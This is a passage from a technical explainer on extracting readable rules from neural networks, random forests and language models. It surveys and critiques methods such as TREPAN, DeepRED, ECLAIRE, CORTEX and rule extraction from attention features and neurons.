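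Thrun tried the method on a network that had learned to calculate the position of a robot arm from the angles of its joints. He wanted to find rules for which angles were safe and which would drive the arm into the table. The algorithm started from a random position, proved a rule for that single point, and then widened the ranges of angles as long as it could prove the rule. One rule it found was that the arm is safe if its second joint is at no more than 90.5° and its third at no more than 27.3°. This rule covered 17.1% of all possible positions.

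Most rules covered far less. On average, the first 10 rules covered 30.2% of the space, the first 100 covered 47.8%, the first 1,000 covered 61.6% and the first 10,000 covered 84.4%. Thrun writes that 11 rules were enough to cover half the space, which does not fit these figures. Near the table, the boundary between safe and unsafe is curved, and no finite number of box-shaped rules can fill the space beside a curve. Thrun doubted that compact, accurate rules exist for every network and wrote that "neural networks are their own best description". Running so many linear programs was also slow. Duch considers the method's rules numerous and too specific.

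This method doesn't fit the 1995 categories well. *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) lists it as pedagogical, because its rules connect inputs directly to outputs, and lists NofM as eclectic, but both algorithms need the network's weights to run.

### Deeper networks

Most early decompositional methods handled only networks with one hidden layer, a layer of units between the inputs and the outputs. DeepRED, an algorithm by Zilke and colleagues, extended an earlier single-layer method to networks of any depth. It runs the training examples through the network, records every unit's activation, and works backward from the output.

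DeepRED first trains a decision tree to predict the network's output from the activations in the last hidden layer. A path through the tree might give the rule "if h₂ > 0.5 and h₁ ≤ 0.6, then class 1", where h₁ and h₂ are hidden units. For each condition, such as h₂ > 0.5, DeepRED trains another tree to predict from the previous layer whether it holds, and continues until it reaches the inputs. Finally, it substitutes the rules into one another, layer by layer, and deletes contradictions and repetitions.

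The substitution step takes the most computation. Suppose a rule has four conditions and each can be met in five ways. DeepRED has to combine every way of meeting the first condition with every way of meeting the others, so one rule becomes 5⁴ = 625 rules. Each of these has several conditions of its own, so the number of rules multiplies again at the next layer. Zilke and colleagues gave each run up to 24 hours and 10,000 megabytes of memory, and about 46% of the runs exceeded one of these limits, mostly the memory limit. On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, only 4 of 21 runs finished, and only after the researchers had removed less important inputs.

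DeepRED did best on a network that Zilke and colleagues built by hand to compute XOR, which is true when an odd number of its eight inputs are on. From 150 of the 256 possible inputs, DeepRED extracted rules that matched the network perfectly on the rest. A decision tree trained only on the network's outputs did no better than chance. DeepRED had an advantage because the network combines a few inputs at a time, in stages, and DeepRED could look inside and learn each stage separately. But its rules used 1,024 conditions to list all 128 input combinations that make XOR true, and a person reading them might never notice that the network checks whether the number of inputs that are on is odd.

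*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduces ECLAIRE, an algorithm that avoids the multiplication. ECLAIRE first learns rules that predict the network's output from each hidden layer separately. For each rule, it then finds the training examples that meet all of the rule's conditions and learns new rules that identify those examples directly from the inputs. It therefore replaces a rule with four conditions in one step, rather than replacing each condition separately and combining the results. Its running time grows polynomially with the number of examples and layers, while DeepRED's grows exponentially.

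They compared ECLAIRE with an updated version of DeepRED and with a pedagogical method that learns rules only from the network's predictions on the training examples. The table gives each method's average fidelity on held-out examples, with its average number of rules in brackets.

| Task | DeepRED | ECLAIRE | Pedagogical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two inputs, with eight irrelevant ones | 88.1% (9,150) | 91.4% (87) | 53.0% (1) |
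| Breast cancer, receptor status | 92.3% (4,141) | 94.7% (48) | 93.0% (22) |
| Breast cancer, tumour type | 89.3% (599) | 89.4% (30) | 89.3% (13) |
| Particle physics, MAGIC data | 81.0% (5,143) | 87.4% (396) | 85.4% (58) |
| Particle physics, MiniBooNE data | 86.4% (263) | 94.6% (1,485) | 94.1% (151) |
| Recognizing 26 letters | 4.1% (16,203) | 55.7% (1,219) | 60.3% (468) |

ECLAIRE is a large improvement on DeepRED, but its advantage over the pedagogical method is much less clear. Except on XOR, an artificial task that is notoriously hard for decision trees, looking inside the network raised fidelity by at most 2 percentage points and at least doubled the number of rules. On the letters it lowered fidelity. It also took longer, about 49 minutes on the MiniBooNE data compared with 87 seconds. A user who wants a short, faithful summary of an ordinary network may gain little from looking inside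 it.

DeepRED and ECLAIRE also lack the guarantee that Thrun's method provides. Both learn from activations on training examples instead of reasoning about the weights, so their rules are statistical approximations. A fidelity of 94.6% is an average over held-out cases that resemble the training data, and it doesn't guarantee that the rules will match the network on any particular new input.

### Rules about hidden units

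Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, drop the layer-by-layer substitution altogether. Their method starts from a single layer, usually near the output, and looks for units that respond to one class more than to the others. For a unit with activation z and a class c, it looks for the threshold t with the highest purity:

purity(t) = (share of class c with z ≥ t) + (share of other classes with z < t).

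A unit that separates the classes perfectly scores 2, and one that is unrelated to the class scores about 1. The method keeps the highest-scoring units for each class and turns each unit into a yes-or-no statement, such as "unit 12 is above 0.7". It then collects the combinations of true and false statements that occur in that class's training examples and uses a decision tree to reduce them to a shorter set of rules.

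On the MAGIC data, the resulting rule set had 6 rules and a fidelity of 90.8%, while ECLAIRE's had 392 rules and a fidelity of 87.4% in the same test. On the XOR task, its fidelity was slightly lower than ECLAIRE's.

Geng and colleagues then applied the method to a version of DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, that was trained to sort tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. Rules based on the last of its six layers classified 80.58% of the tweets correctly, compared with 80.59% for the model itself. Rules based on the first layer classified only 38.92% correctly.

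The rules extracted from the last layer match the network's accuracy, but this doesn't show that they have high fidelity, because two classifiers can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes. The rules also refer to hidden units. Most of the model's computation happens before the last layer, and a condition such as "unit 12 is above 0.7" doesn't explain it.

To link the hidden units to words, Geng and colleagues hid individual words in the tweets and checked whether a rule stopped applying. For sadness, the first layers depended mostly on words like "the" and "of", and the last layer on words like "sad", "lost" and "depression". They compared the resulting keywords with a standard emotion dictionary by F1 score, which combines the share of sad tweets a method finds with the share of its finds that are really sad, and has a maximum of 1. The keywords scored 0.499 and the dictionary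 0.297, but translating hidden units into words still seems to lose much of what the model does.

### The difficulty of checking a rule

If extraction methods only approximate, one might extract a rule by any means and then check whether it is true of the network. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studied how hard this is for networks of ReLU units, which output their weighted sum, including a constant, when it is positive and zero otherwise. A rule here has the form

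φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)) for every input x,

where φ is a condition on the input and ψ a condition on the network's output N(x).

Wurm proved that checking such rules is co-NP-complete, including rules that use simple ranges, M-of-N conditions and several other forms. Someone with a counterexample can quickly show that a rule is false, but every known algorithm for confirming true rules sometimes takes exponential time. The proof turns any logical formula in a standard form into a network whose output reaches 1 only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. The rule "the output is always below 1" then holds exactly when the formula has no solution, so a fast way to check rules would also be a fast way to solve a well-known class of hard problems.

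This result concerns the worst case. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that programs for verifying networks have become much more practical in recent years, though the general problem is still hard. The leading family of these programs propagates provable bounds on each unit's value through the network, much as Thrun's method propagates intervals.

Ideally, a set of rules would be consistent, meaning that some network could obey all of them, and exhaustive, meaning that they fix the output for every input. Wurm's other main result is that a finite set of range, M-of-N or similar linear rules can have both properties only if the network computes a constant. If the output varies, it varies within some small box of inputs where each rule's condition either holds throughout or fails throughout. A second network could do the same computation but first shift inputs slightly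 within that box. Its outputs there would all be values that the first network also produces in the box, so it would break no rule, but it would compute a different function.

The theorem concerns the network's exact numerical output. A finite set of rules can still describe exactly which class a ReLU network predicts, because the network is linear for any fixed pattern of active and inactive units. But a network with n ReLU units may have up to 2ⁿ patterns, so the full list of rules could be far too long to read.

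### Networks built as formulas

Another way to avoid approximation is to restrict the network so that it is already a formula. *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) describes circuits with numerical weights. The training procedure proves that each circuit agrees with its logical formula on every input in a stated domain.

Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, uses a logic in which statements can be partly true, with values from 0 to 1. In Łukasiewicz logic, "not x" is 1 − x, and the two main ways to combine statements are

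x and y = max(0, x + y − 1), x or y = min(1, x + y).

These are sums cut off at 0 or 1, and a simple unit computes the same kind of sum. If a unit adds two inputs with weights of 1, subtracts 1 and cuts off the result, it computes "and" exactly. Without the subtraction it computes "or", and a weight of −1 with a suitable constant gives "not". So if training can bring every weight to −1, 0 or 1 and every constant to the right whole number, a person can read the formula from the network. Fidelity is then perfect because the formula is exactly what the network computes, even for partly true inputs, where the on-off reading of unit Z failed.

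Leandro's best example comes from MONK-3, an artificial benchmark with noisy training labels. In one run, training produced a network equivalent to the formula "not (body shape or jacket colour)", where each name stands for a particular value of that attribute. It classified 97.2% of the test cases correctly, while the same training method averaged 71.4% over ten runs on that benchmark. This was the only formula in the experiments that Leandro could read from the network without approximation.

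The restriction on weights makes training unreliable. Leandro compared three methods on six datasets. One produced whole-number weights in all ten runs on MONK-3 but in none on a breast cancer dataset. The other two always produced whole-number weights, but turning their networks into formulas usually required a further approximation step. One of these two gave the same answer for every case on five of the six datasets. No method averaged more than 71.4% accuracy on any dataset.

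Leandro also presents a formula for heart disease that uses 5 of 22 recorded features and was right for 85.0% of 61 test patients. Any doctor could check it by hand with the definitions above. But it is hard to tell how typical the formula is, because in the main comparison the method that produced it scored exactly 60.0% in all ten runs on that dataset, about the same as calling every patient healthy.

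## How are rules learned by questioning a model from outside?

Most of the methods above need a network's weights or activations, but a bank that licenses a credit model from another company may have access to neither. The bank can still run the model on any applicant, real or invented, and record the output. Query-based, or pedagogical, extraction learns rules from these records.

This approach also removes a problem with ordinary decision trees. A tree-learning algorithm divides its training examples at every question. If it starts with 300 patients and each question splits them evenly, about 19 remain in each branch after four questions and 9 after five. The algorithm has to choose the next question based on those few patients, so the lower questions are often poorly chosen. Collecting more patients with known diagnoses would be expensive. But a surrogate only has to imitate the model,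 which can label an invented patient almost instantly, so the algorithm never runs out of examples.

### How TREPAN grows a tree

Craven and Shavlik built TREPAN on this idea. The algorithm takes a trained network and its training examples, and replaces each recorded label with the network's output. The network serves as an "oracle", whose answers the algorithm treats as correct by definition.

Suppose TREPAN is imitating the lending network, and its first question is whether the applicant has missed more than two payments. To choose the next question for applicants who have, it gathers the training examples in that branch. If there are fewer than a set minimum (1,000 in the experiments), it generates the rest. For each generated applicant, it picks a number of missed payments above two and draws each other feature separately from that feature's values in the training data. The network then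 labels the generated applicants.

To find a question, TREPAN first looks for the single condition that best separates the network's outputs, such as "heavily in debt". It then tries to extend this into an M-of-N rule, like those NofM extracts, by adding one condition at a time and either keeping M the same or raising it by one. For example, "heavily in debt" could become "heavily in debt or out of work" (1 of 2) or "heavily in debt and out of work" (2 of 2). TREPAN keeps adding conditions as long as each one improves the separation. It doesn't use the same feature in two M-of-N questions on the same path, because inventing an applicant who satisfies both could require solving a hard logic problem.

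Most tree algorithms finish one branch before starting another. TREPAN always extends the branch where the tree has the most fidelity to gain, using the score

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at point n, and fidelity(n) is the tree's fidelity on those cases. If 40% of cases reach one point and the tree matches the network on 95% of them, the score is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. A point that only 10% of cases reach, with 70% fidelity, scores 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so TREPAN extends it first. The score is simply the share of all cases that the tree gets wrong at that point.

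TREPAN stops extending a branch when nearly all the cases in it seem to get the same output. In the experiments, it had to establish with 95% confidence that at least 95% of them did. Craven (1996), in the thesis *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, derives how many cases this takes if every one of them gets the same output:

n = z²(1 − ε) / ε.

Here ε is the tolerated share of exceptions, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With ε at 5%, the formula gives 52 cases. The user can also limit the size of the whole tree, and Craven and Shavlik set the limit at 15 questions.

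### TREPAN's results

They tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognizing promoters, finding the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and predicting US Congress members' party from their votes. For comparison, they ran C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the recorded labels. Each C4.5 question contains one condition, while a TREPAN question can contain several. All the percentages below are for held-out cases.

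| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions, TREPAN / C4.5 | Conditions, TREPAN / C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 / 17.5 | 20.8 / 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 / 11.2 | 23.8 / 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 / 155.0 | 36.0 / 155.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 / 20.1 | 20.8 / 20.1 |

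On heart disease, TREPAN classified about 33 more of the 303 patients correctly than C4.5 did. M-of-N questions alone don't explain this advantage, because ID2-of-3, which also uses them but learns from the recorded labels, reached only 74.6%. TREPAN was more accurate than both C4.5 and ID2-of-3 on every task, and the differences were statistically significant on all but the promoter task.

However, these tasks favour TREPAN. Craven reuses all four in his thesis, where he explains that he chose his tasks because networks predict better than ordinary trees on them. If a network is no better than an ordinary tree, a tree that imitates the network has no obvious advantage as a predictor, though it may still help someone who wants to know about the network.

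The trees are also harder to read than the number of questions suggests. One of the thesis's trees for protein coding has only two questions, but the first asks whether at least 11 of 13 conditions hold, and the second whether at least 14 of 28 do. Each condition is the presence or absence of a particular three-letter DNA word. A biologist could apply this tree by hand but might struggle to say what it means.

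A tree for heart disease is easier to question. It predicts that a patient is healthy if at least 4 of 10 conditions hold, and one of the ten is high fasting blood sugar. A doctor would probably find it odd that high blood sugar counts towards a healthy prediction. She can't tell from the tree whether the oddity comes from the patients' records, the network or TREPAN's search, but she has something specific to investigate.

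### Inputs that could not exist

Because TREPAN draws features separately, it can generate an applicant who is 19 years old and has spent 25 years in the same job. The network's training data included no one like this, so its output for such an applicant means very little, but TREPAN still treats it as correct. Impossible applicants also make TREPAN overestimate how many applicants reach branches that few real people enter, so it may use up its limited number of questions there.

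The problem grows quickly with the number of related features. Suppose two yes-or-no features always agree in reality, and each is "yes" half the time. If an algorithm draws them separately, half the combinations it produces are impossible. With ten such pairs, only one invented input in 1,024 could be real.

Craven acknowledged this weakness and tried to reduce it. The version of TREPAN in the thesis can re-estimate the features' values within a branch, so a branch of young applicants gets job histories typical of young applicants. Re-estimating made almost no difference on any of six classification tasks.

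One of those tasks was to diagnose faults in local telephone lines. The model combined the outputs of 20 networks, and many of its 23 features depended on one another. TREPAN's fidelity was 89.3% with invented inputs and more than 95% when it used only the real training examples. Craven attributes the lower fidelity to invented inputs that misrepresented how the features were related. This is plausible, although he didn't count how many of the invented inputs were impossible.

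Invented inputs helped on three of the other tasks, including heart disease and promoters. Without them, the trees for those two tasks often became less faithful as they grew, presumably because they had too few examples to learn from. Invented inputs made little difference on voting or on protein coding, which has 20,000 examples. The method's assumption is therefore often good enough, but a user should check it by building the tree with and without invented inputs and comparing fidelity on real held-out cases.

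Another option is to use real cases with no recorded label. Craven suggests stretches of DNA that biologists have not yet characterized and logs of a robot's sensor readings. A bank could use the applicants it refused, since it only needs the model's output for them.

Craven points out that sampling evenly from all possible inputs, instead of only realistic ones, is reasonable for someone who wants a description that is equally faithful everywhere. For example, an auditor might care a great deal about how a lending model treats rare kinds of applicant, and a tree that concentrates on common kinds could describe the rare ones badly. But in Craven's tests, sampling evenly lowered fidelity on real cases in three of the six tasks, most of all on the telephone faults.

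### Measuring fidelity in each leaf

A tree with 90% fidelity may match the model almost perfectly in one branch and do little better than chance in another. In *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022) attach an estimate of fidelity to each leaf, where a path through the tree ends. They build the tree from real training examples labelled by a network, which avoids impossible inputs.

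The simplest way to estimate a leaf's fidelity is to count. If a network classifies 19 of the 20 training patients in a leaf as ill, the tree labels the leaf "ill" with an estimated fidelity of 95%. This estimate tends to be too high, because the algorithm chose its questions to separate those same patients. On 25 data sets, the average excess was 6 percentage points, and on one data set of sonar readings it was 19.

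Johansson and colleagues correct the tree's estimates with a technique called Venn-Abers calibration. They set aside a third of the training data, run these calibration cases through both the tree and the network, and fit a curve that converts the tree's estimates into observed frequencies. The curve can rise or stay level, but it can't fall. For each new case, they fit the curve twice, once as if the network's output were positive and once as if it were negative. The two results form the ends of an interval, which is wide when there are few similar calibration cases.

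Calibration cut the average gap between estimated and actual fidelity from 6.4 to 1.8 percentage points, and the gap shrank on 22 of the 25 data sets. Fidelity itself hardly changed, at 88.3% before and 88.2% after. The better estimates let a user see where the tree is a poor copy of the model.

In one example, a network trained on 12,665 molecules predicted whether a molecule would block an enzyme that helps the body break down drugs. It was right 76.4% of the time. One leaf of the extracted tree covers molecules that dissolve easily in water and predicts that the network will classify them as not blocking the enzyme, with a fidelity between 96.1% and 100%. A chemist can compare that rule with what she knows. Another leaf has a fidelity between 45.1% and 65.6%, so she would learn almost nothing about the network from its label.

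Johansson and colleagues compared estimated and actual fidelity over whole data sets and within five broad bands, so the estimate for a particular leaf could still be off. Their tests therefore don't establish their claim that a user would always know exactly how well the tree approximates the model for every case. The intervals also depend on new cases resembling the calibration cases.

### Describing a random forest

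Query-based methods work on any model that maps features to outputs, including a random forest. Each tree in a forest is readable on its own, but nobody can follow hundreds of them at once. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 ways to describe a forest of 500 trees. Nine learn from the forest's outputs on the training examples, without generating new examples. The other three use the structure of the trees.

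The researchers used 67 public data sets and 11 simulations, each repeated 100 times. They kept the descriptions to similar sizes where the software allowed it, usually by requiring every leaf to hold at least a tenth of the training examples. They measured fidelity and whether a description used the same variables as the forest. In the simulations, they also knew which variables affected the outcome.

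No method was best at everything. The table shows four that stood out.

| Method | What it builds | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | A tree with a linear formula in each leaf | Closest to the forest's predictions on 23 of 28 data sets with numerical outcomes | The formulas add complexity that the number of splits leaves out |
| inTrees | An ordered list of rules taken from the forest's trees | Best average rank for fidelity on 39 classification data sets | Among the worst at predicting numerical outcomes |
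| Most representative tree | Nothing new: it selects the tree most like the others | Closest to the forest's use of variables | As many as 671 splits in one simulation |
| Artificial representative tree | A new tree that resembles those in the forest | Very short, with two to five splits in the simulations | Often far from the forest's predictions |

The result for inTrees is a little surprising, because it takes rules from the forest's branches and assigns each a prediction based on the recorded labels, rather than trying to copy the forest's outputs. Ordinary trees trained on the forest's outputs came next. Looking inside the model may help more with a forest than it did with the neural networks in Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' tests, since a forest already consists of rules.

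A method's fidelity to the forest's predictions was often a poor guide to whether it used the same variables. In one simulation, the outcome depended on whether exactly one of two variables was on. A method called RuleFit matched the forest's predictions best, but it chose quite different variables. A user who took its rules as an account of how the forest worked would be misled.

Some descriptions were also misleading about which variables affect the outcome. In a simulation where 8 of 100 variables mattered, a linear formula fitted to the forest's outputs typically included all 8 and about 22 irrelevant ones. A method called node harvest typically found 7 of the 8 and included no irrelevant ones. But it is hard to recommend, because it used many overlapping rules and its software produced results for only 13 of the 28 data sets with numerical outcomes.

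Mairhöfer and colleagues mostly used default settings, and six of the methods had no suitable software for classification, so the rankings could change. They advise trying several different kinds of description on one's own data and choosing the simplest stable one that performs about as well as the rest.

### When some disagreements matter more

Fidelity counts every disagreement equally, but some do far more harm than others. Craven used TREPAN to describe a network that controlled the elevators in a simulated building by deciding whether each should stop or continue. The resulting tree had four questions and chose the same action as the network about 90% of the time. The network chose actions by estimating the long-run value of each, mostly in terms of passengers' waiting times. When the tree chose a different action, the network's estimates for the two actions were usually almost equal,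 so by these estimates most of the disagreements would have done little harm.

Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025), in *CORTEX*, build costs into the surrogate. An ordinary tree gives each leaf the label that is most common among its examples, while CORTEX chooses the cheapest. If a leaf contains nᵢ examples of class i, and C(i, k) is the cost of labelling one of them k, then the cost of giving the whole leaf the label k is

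cost(k) = Σᵢ nᵢ C(i, k).

Users can supply their own costs. By default, CORTEX calculates them from the number of examples in each class, Nᵢ:

C(i, k) = (Nᵢ + Nₖ) / Nᵢ.

Suppose a network classifies 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients as ill. The penalty for missing one of them is 1,000/100, or 10, and the penalty for wrongly labelling one of the others as ill is 1,000/900, or about 1.1. CORTEX then labels a leaf "ill" whenever the network classifies more than 10% of the patients in it as ill. The tree will disagree with the network about many patients in such leaves, but it will miss fewer of those the network classifies as ill.

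These default costs reflect how rare a class is rather than how much an error matters. If the clinic switched to testing the general public and the network flagged only 20 people in 1,000, the ratio between the two costs would rise from 9 to 49, even though a missed illness would be no worse than before. A clinic that knows its costs should therefore enter them itself.

Kopanja and colleagues compared CORTEX with five other methods, including TREPAN and an ordinary tree adjusted for rare classes, for describing neural networks trained on eight data sets. CORTEX produced between 10 and 53 rules on average, depending on the data set, and the ordinary tree produced between 16 and 175. On the credit data, CORTEX had 12 rules and a fidelity of 87.5%, while the ordinary tree had 38 rules and a fidelity of 100%.

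The ordinary tree's perfect score on all eight data sets suggests that the researchers measured fidelity on the same cases they had used to build the trees. If so, the figures show how well each tree fit the network's outputs on those cases, and fidelity on new cases may be much lower. The ordinary tree's size is also a weak standard of comparison, because a tree that grows until it fits every case is usually larger than necessary.

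The comparison with TREPAN is even less reliable. Kopanja and colleagues report that TREPAN produced about 1,500 rules on every data set, which looks like a counting error because the credit surrogates had only 300 cases to describe. CORTEX does seem more sensitive than TREPAN to small changes in the input. When the researchers added random noise, its predictions were less stable than TREPAN's on all eight data sets.

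## Can rules be extracted from language models?

Researchers have extracted rules for parts of language models and for narrow kinds of behaviour, but not for a whole general-purpose language model. One obstacle is that earlier methods build their conditions from the columns of a table. A bank's records have a column for missed payments, so a rule can use the condition "missed more than two payments". Text has no such columns, although an algorithm could treat the presence of each word as a condition. But many conditions people would want, such as "the topic is controversial", don't correspond to any one word, so someone has to invent them first.

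The other obstacle is that a single language model may translate, write code and answer medical questions, whereas the lending network only predicts default. Researchers therefore usually study one task or one component at a time.

Researchers can make the first problem easier by choosing a task whose data already comes in columns. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) describes prompting a language model about many simulated patients, each with recorded facts such as blood pressure and kidney disease, and fitting a simpler model to its answers.

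Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, converted text into a table of numbers. Five language models, including GPT-4o, explained thousands of topics related to climate, health and gender equality. Each model also rated every topic from 1 to 5 on 11 scales, such as how common, positive or controversial it is. Software then measured properties of the explanations, such as length and readability, and an algorithm called RuleSHAP looked for rules that predicted these properties from the ratings.

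To test whether the extracted rules were right, Sovrano planted known rules for RuleSHAP to find. In one case, software instructed the model to answer in a single sentence unless the topic had the highest rating for commonness. RuleSHAP's top-ranked rule exactly matched the planted one 57% of the time on average, and 79% for GPT-4o. It did worst, at 40%, on a set of instructions that included a disconnected condition, where a rating of 1, 3 or 5 triggered convoluted language but 2 or 4 did not.

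These results are encouraging because the method needs only a model's outputs, so it works on large commercial models. But the planted rules used the same scales as RuleSHAP, so the right conditions were always available. In a real audit, nobody would know whether the list of scales included the one that mattered. RuleSHAP also produced 2,316 rules for GPT-4o, too many to read without relying on its ranking.

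### Rules for attention features

Another approach is to take the conditions from inside the model. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. An attention head is a component that moves information between tokens. At each position, it gives that position and every earlier one a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs a mix of their information in those proportions.

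The individual numbers in these lists rarely mean anything, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network trained to rewrite each list as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. One feature might be active on the word "If" and on almost nothing else. People usually work out what a feature means by reading the passages where it is most active, but this is subjective and can easily miss whatever turns the feature off.

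Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, describe features with rules instead. They take one set of features for the tokens entering an attention head and another for its output. For a given output feature u, they calculate two kinds of score from the head's weights:

value(k) = d_kᵀ W_Vᵀ u,  attn(q, k) = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k.

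Here d_k and d_q are the patterns for input features k and q, and the W's are the head's weight matrices. The value score is how much feature k raises the output feature when the head attends to it. The attention score is how strongly feature q, at the current token, draws attention to feature k at an earlier one. Adding up the attention scores for all pairs of features, each multiplied by how active the two features are, gives a total score s(t, i) between the current token t and an earlier token i. The head's attention weight is then

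a(t, i) = exp(s(t, i)) / Σⱼ exp(s(t, j)).

This is just another way to write what the attention head computes, apart from the autoencoder's error. It becomes a set of rules when a few pairs of features account for most of the result.

If both scores are positive, the pair gives a skip-gram rule, under which the output feature is active when one token appears somewhere before another. For example, a feature in one of GPT-2 small's first-layer heads is active in passages such as "If you want to take the risk, then". Its highest-scoring pair is "If" followed later by "then", and this single rule explains most of the feature's behaviour.

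An absence rule arises when another feature draws attention away and has a negative value score. One output feature is normally active at the end of web addresses, where "://" comes before "com". The word "twitter" draws more attention than "://" and slightly lowers the output feature, so the full rule is "'://' and later 'com', unless 'twitter' appears". If the total attention scores are 2 for "://" and 3 for "twitter", and all other tokens are ignored, the weight on "://" is e² / (e² + e³), or 27%, compared with 100% without "twitter". A second "twitter" would reduce it to 16%. A person who read only the passages where this feature is most active would see many web addresses and might never notice that Twitter's were missing.

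Counting rules depend on how often something appears. Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature that tends to be more active when the word "games" appears several times.

The input dictionary has 24,576 features, which makes about 600 million pairs, far too many to examine them all. The researchers kept the 100 features with the highest value scores and, for each of them, the 100 features that drew the most attention to it. They ranked these 10,000 pairs either by their scores or by how much each pair affected the output feature on a small set of texts.

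They tested skip-gram rules on 100 features from every attention head in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well, but features in higher layers needed more rules and fitted them less well. The test was also fairly easy, because the rules only had to predict whether a feature was active, and were tested on the passages where it was most active and random passages where it was off. Few random passages contain near misses, such as an "If" and a "then" that fail to activate the feature, so the test would rarely detect a rule that applied too broadly.

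Friedman and colleagues give inconsistent figures for how common absence rules are. In the abstract, they report absence rules in over a quarter of features; in the introduction, a distracting feature for over a third; and in the results section, one for the majority. The two lower figures appear to describe the first layer, and absence rules become more common in higher layers, so the majority figure may cover the whole model, but that doesn't explain the difference between a quarter and a third. All three figures also depend on a lenient criterion, since the dictionary need only contain some feature that could distract the head. In ordinary text, the distracting feature was present in only 5% to 25% of the passages that matched a skip-gram rule. The effect is real, though, because the output feature became less active when the researchers inserted the distracting word themselves.

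Even a complete set of such rules would be hard to use. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and Friedman and colleagues' dictionary for each head's output has 2,048 features. At 100 rules per feature, that makes about 29 million rules. These would describe only the attention heads, not the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and contain much of the model. Above the first layer, the input features depend on earlier layers, so a rule's conditions no longer correspond neatly to words.

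A single attention head may also be the wrong unit to describe. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split a language model's weights into simple pieces that add up to the original. They trained the pieces so that only a few were necessary for any input and the rest could be removed in any combination. In the attention layers, the pieces typically spanned several heads. They understood some pieces well enough to edit by hand how the model predicts words about emotions, but the model had only four layers and 67 million parameters. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, apply a related idea to large language models and identify readable components that explain why a model attends to a token, but these are not yet rules.

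### Whole models as short programs

Some small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can be reduced to a few readable lines of code. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translate them into a variant of RASP, a programming language for expressing what transformers compute. The translation is exact if the model's normalization steps, which rescale its internal numbers, can be replaced with simpler linear ones. But the length of the program grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the researchers remove every part that makes little difference to the output. They then try to replace the remaining matrices with simple operations, such as "find the same token". They count the result as a success if it matches the model's answers on at least 90% of inputs.

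One model had learned to find the most frequent character in a string. The first translation of it into a program had 16,201,616 lines. The final program had three, which count how often each character appears and output the most common one.

Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs shorter than 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. On eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, they obtained models that could handle the longer inputs, and the method found short programs for them. The method failed on the other three tasks. On formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, it succeeded for 9 of the 14 models that could handle longer inputs and for none of the 3 that couldn't. A short program therefore seems to exist mainly when a model has learned a general procedure. For other models, extraction may fail because there is no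 short program to find.

Huang and colleagues think a whole language model probably couldn't be written as a simple program, because its training data is so varied. It might still contain small programs for particular tasks. One program they extracted finds an earlier copy of the current token and outputs whatever followed it. Other researchers have found the same mechanism in real language models.

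### Rules tied to neurons

Earlier research suggests that language models do arithmetic with many neurons that each respond to a particular pattern, such as a number ending in 0, rather than with one general method. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) presents MechaRule, a four-step method meant to find a rule for each important neuron.

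1. A language model compares problems that the model under study solved with problems it got wrong, and proposes conditions that might separate them. Examples are "first operand divisible by 3" and "result between 175 and 200". A program must be able to check each condition.
2. RuleSHAP combines the conditions into if-then rules that separate successes from failures.
3. The researchers use these rules to choose groups of problems, and disable neurons to see which ones change the outcomes. A neuron here is one number in the output of a feed-forward layer, and disabling it means replacing it with its average value.
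4. For each neuron that matters, RuleSHAP looks for a rule that predicts which outcomes will change when that neuron is disabled.

In one model, the third step started with 43,008 candidate neurons. Testing each separately would be slow, so MechaRule disables a large group at once. If this clearly changes fewer than 20% of outcomes, it drops the whole group. Otherwise, it splits the group in half and repeats the test until single neurons remain.

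The problems used addition, subtraction, multiplication and division on whole numbers up to 299. Sovrano and colleagues counted a rule as good if its Matthews correlation with the actual changes was at least 0.70 on held-out problems. This correlation is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random guesses.

| Model | Problems solved | Neurons located | Neurons with a good rule |
|---|---|---|---|
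| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 |
| GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 |

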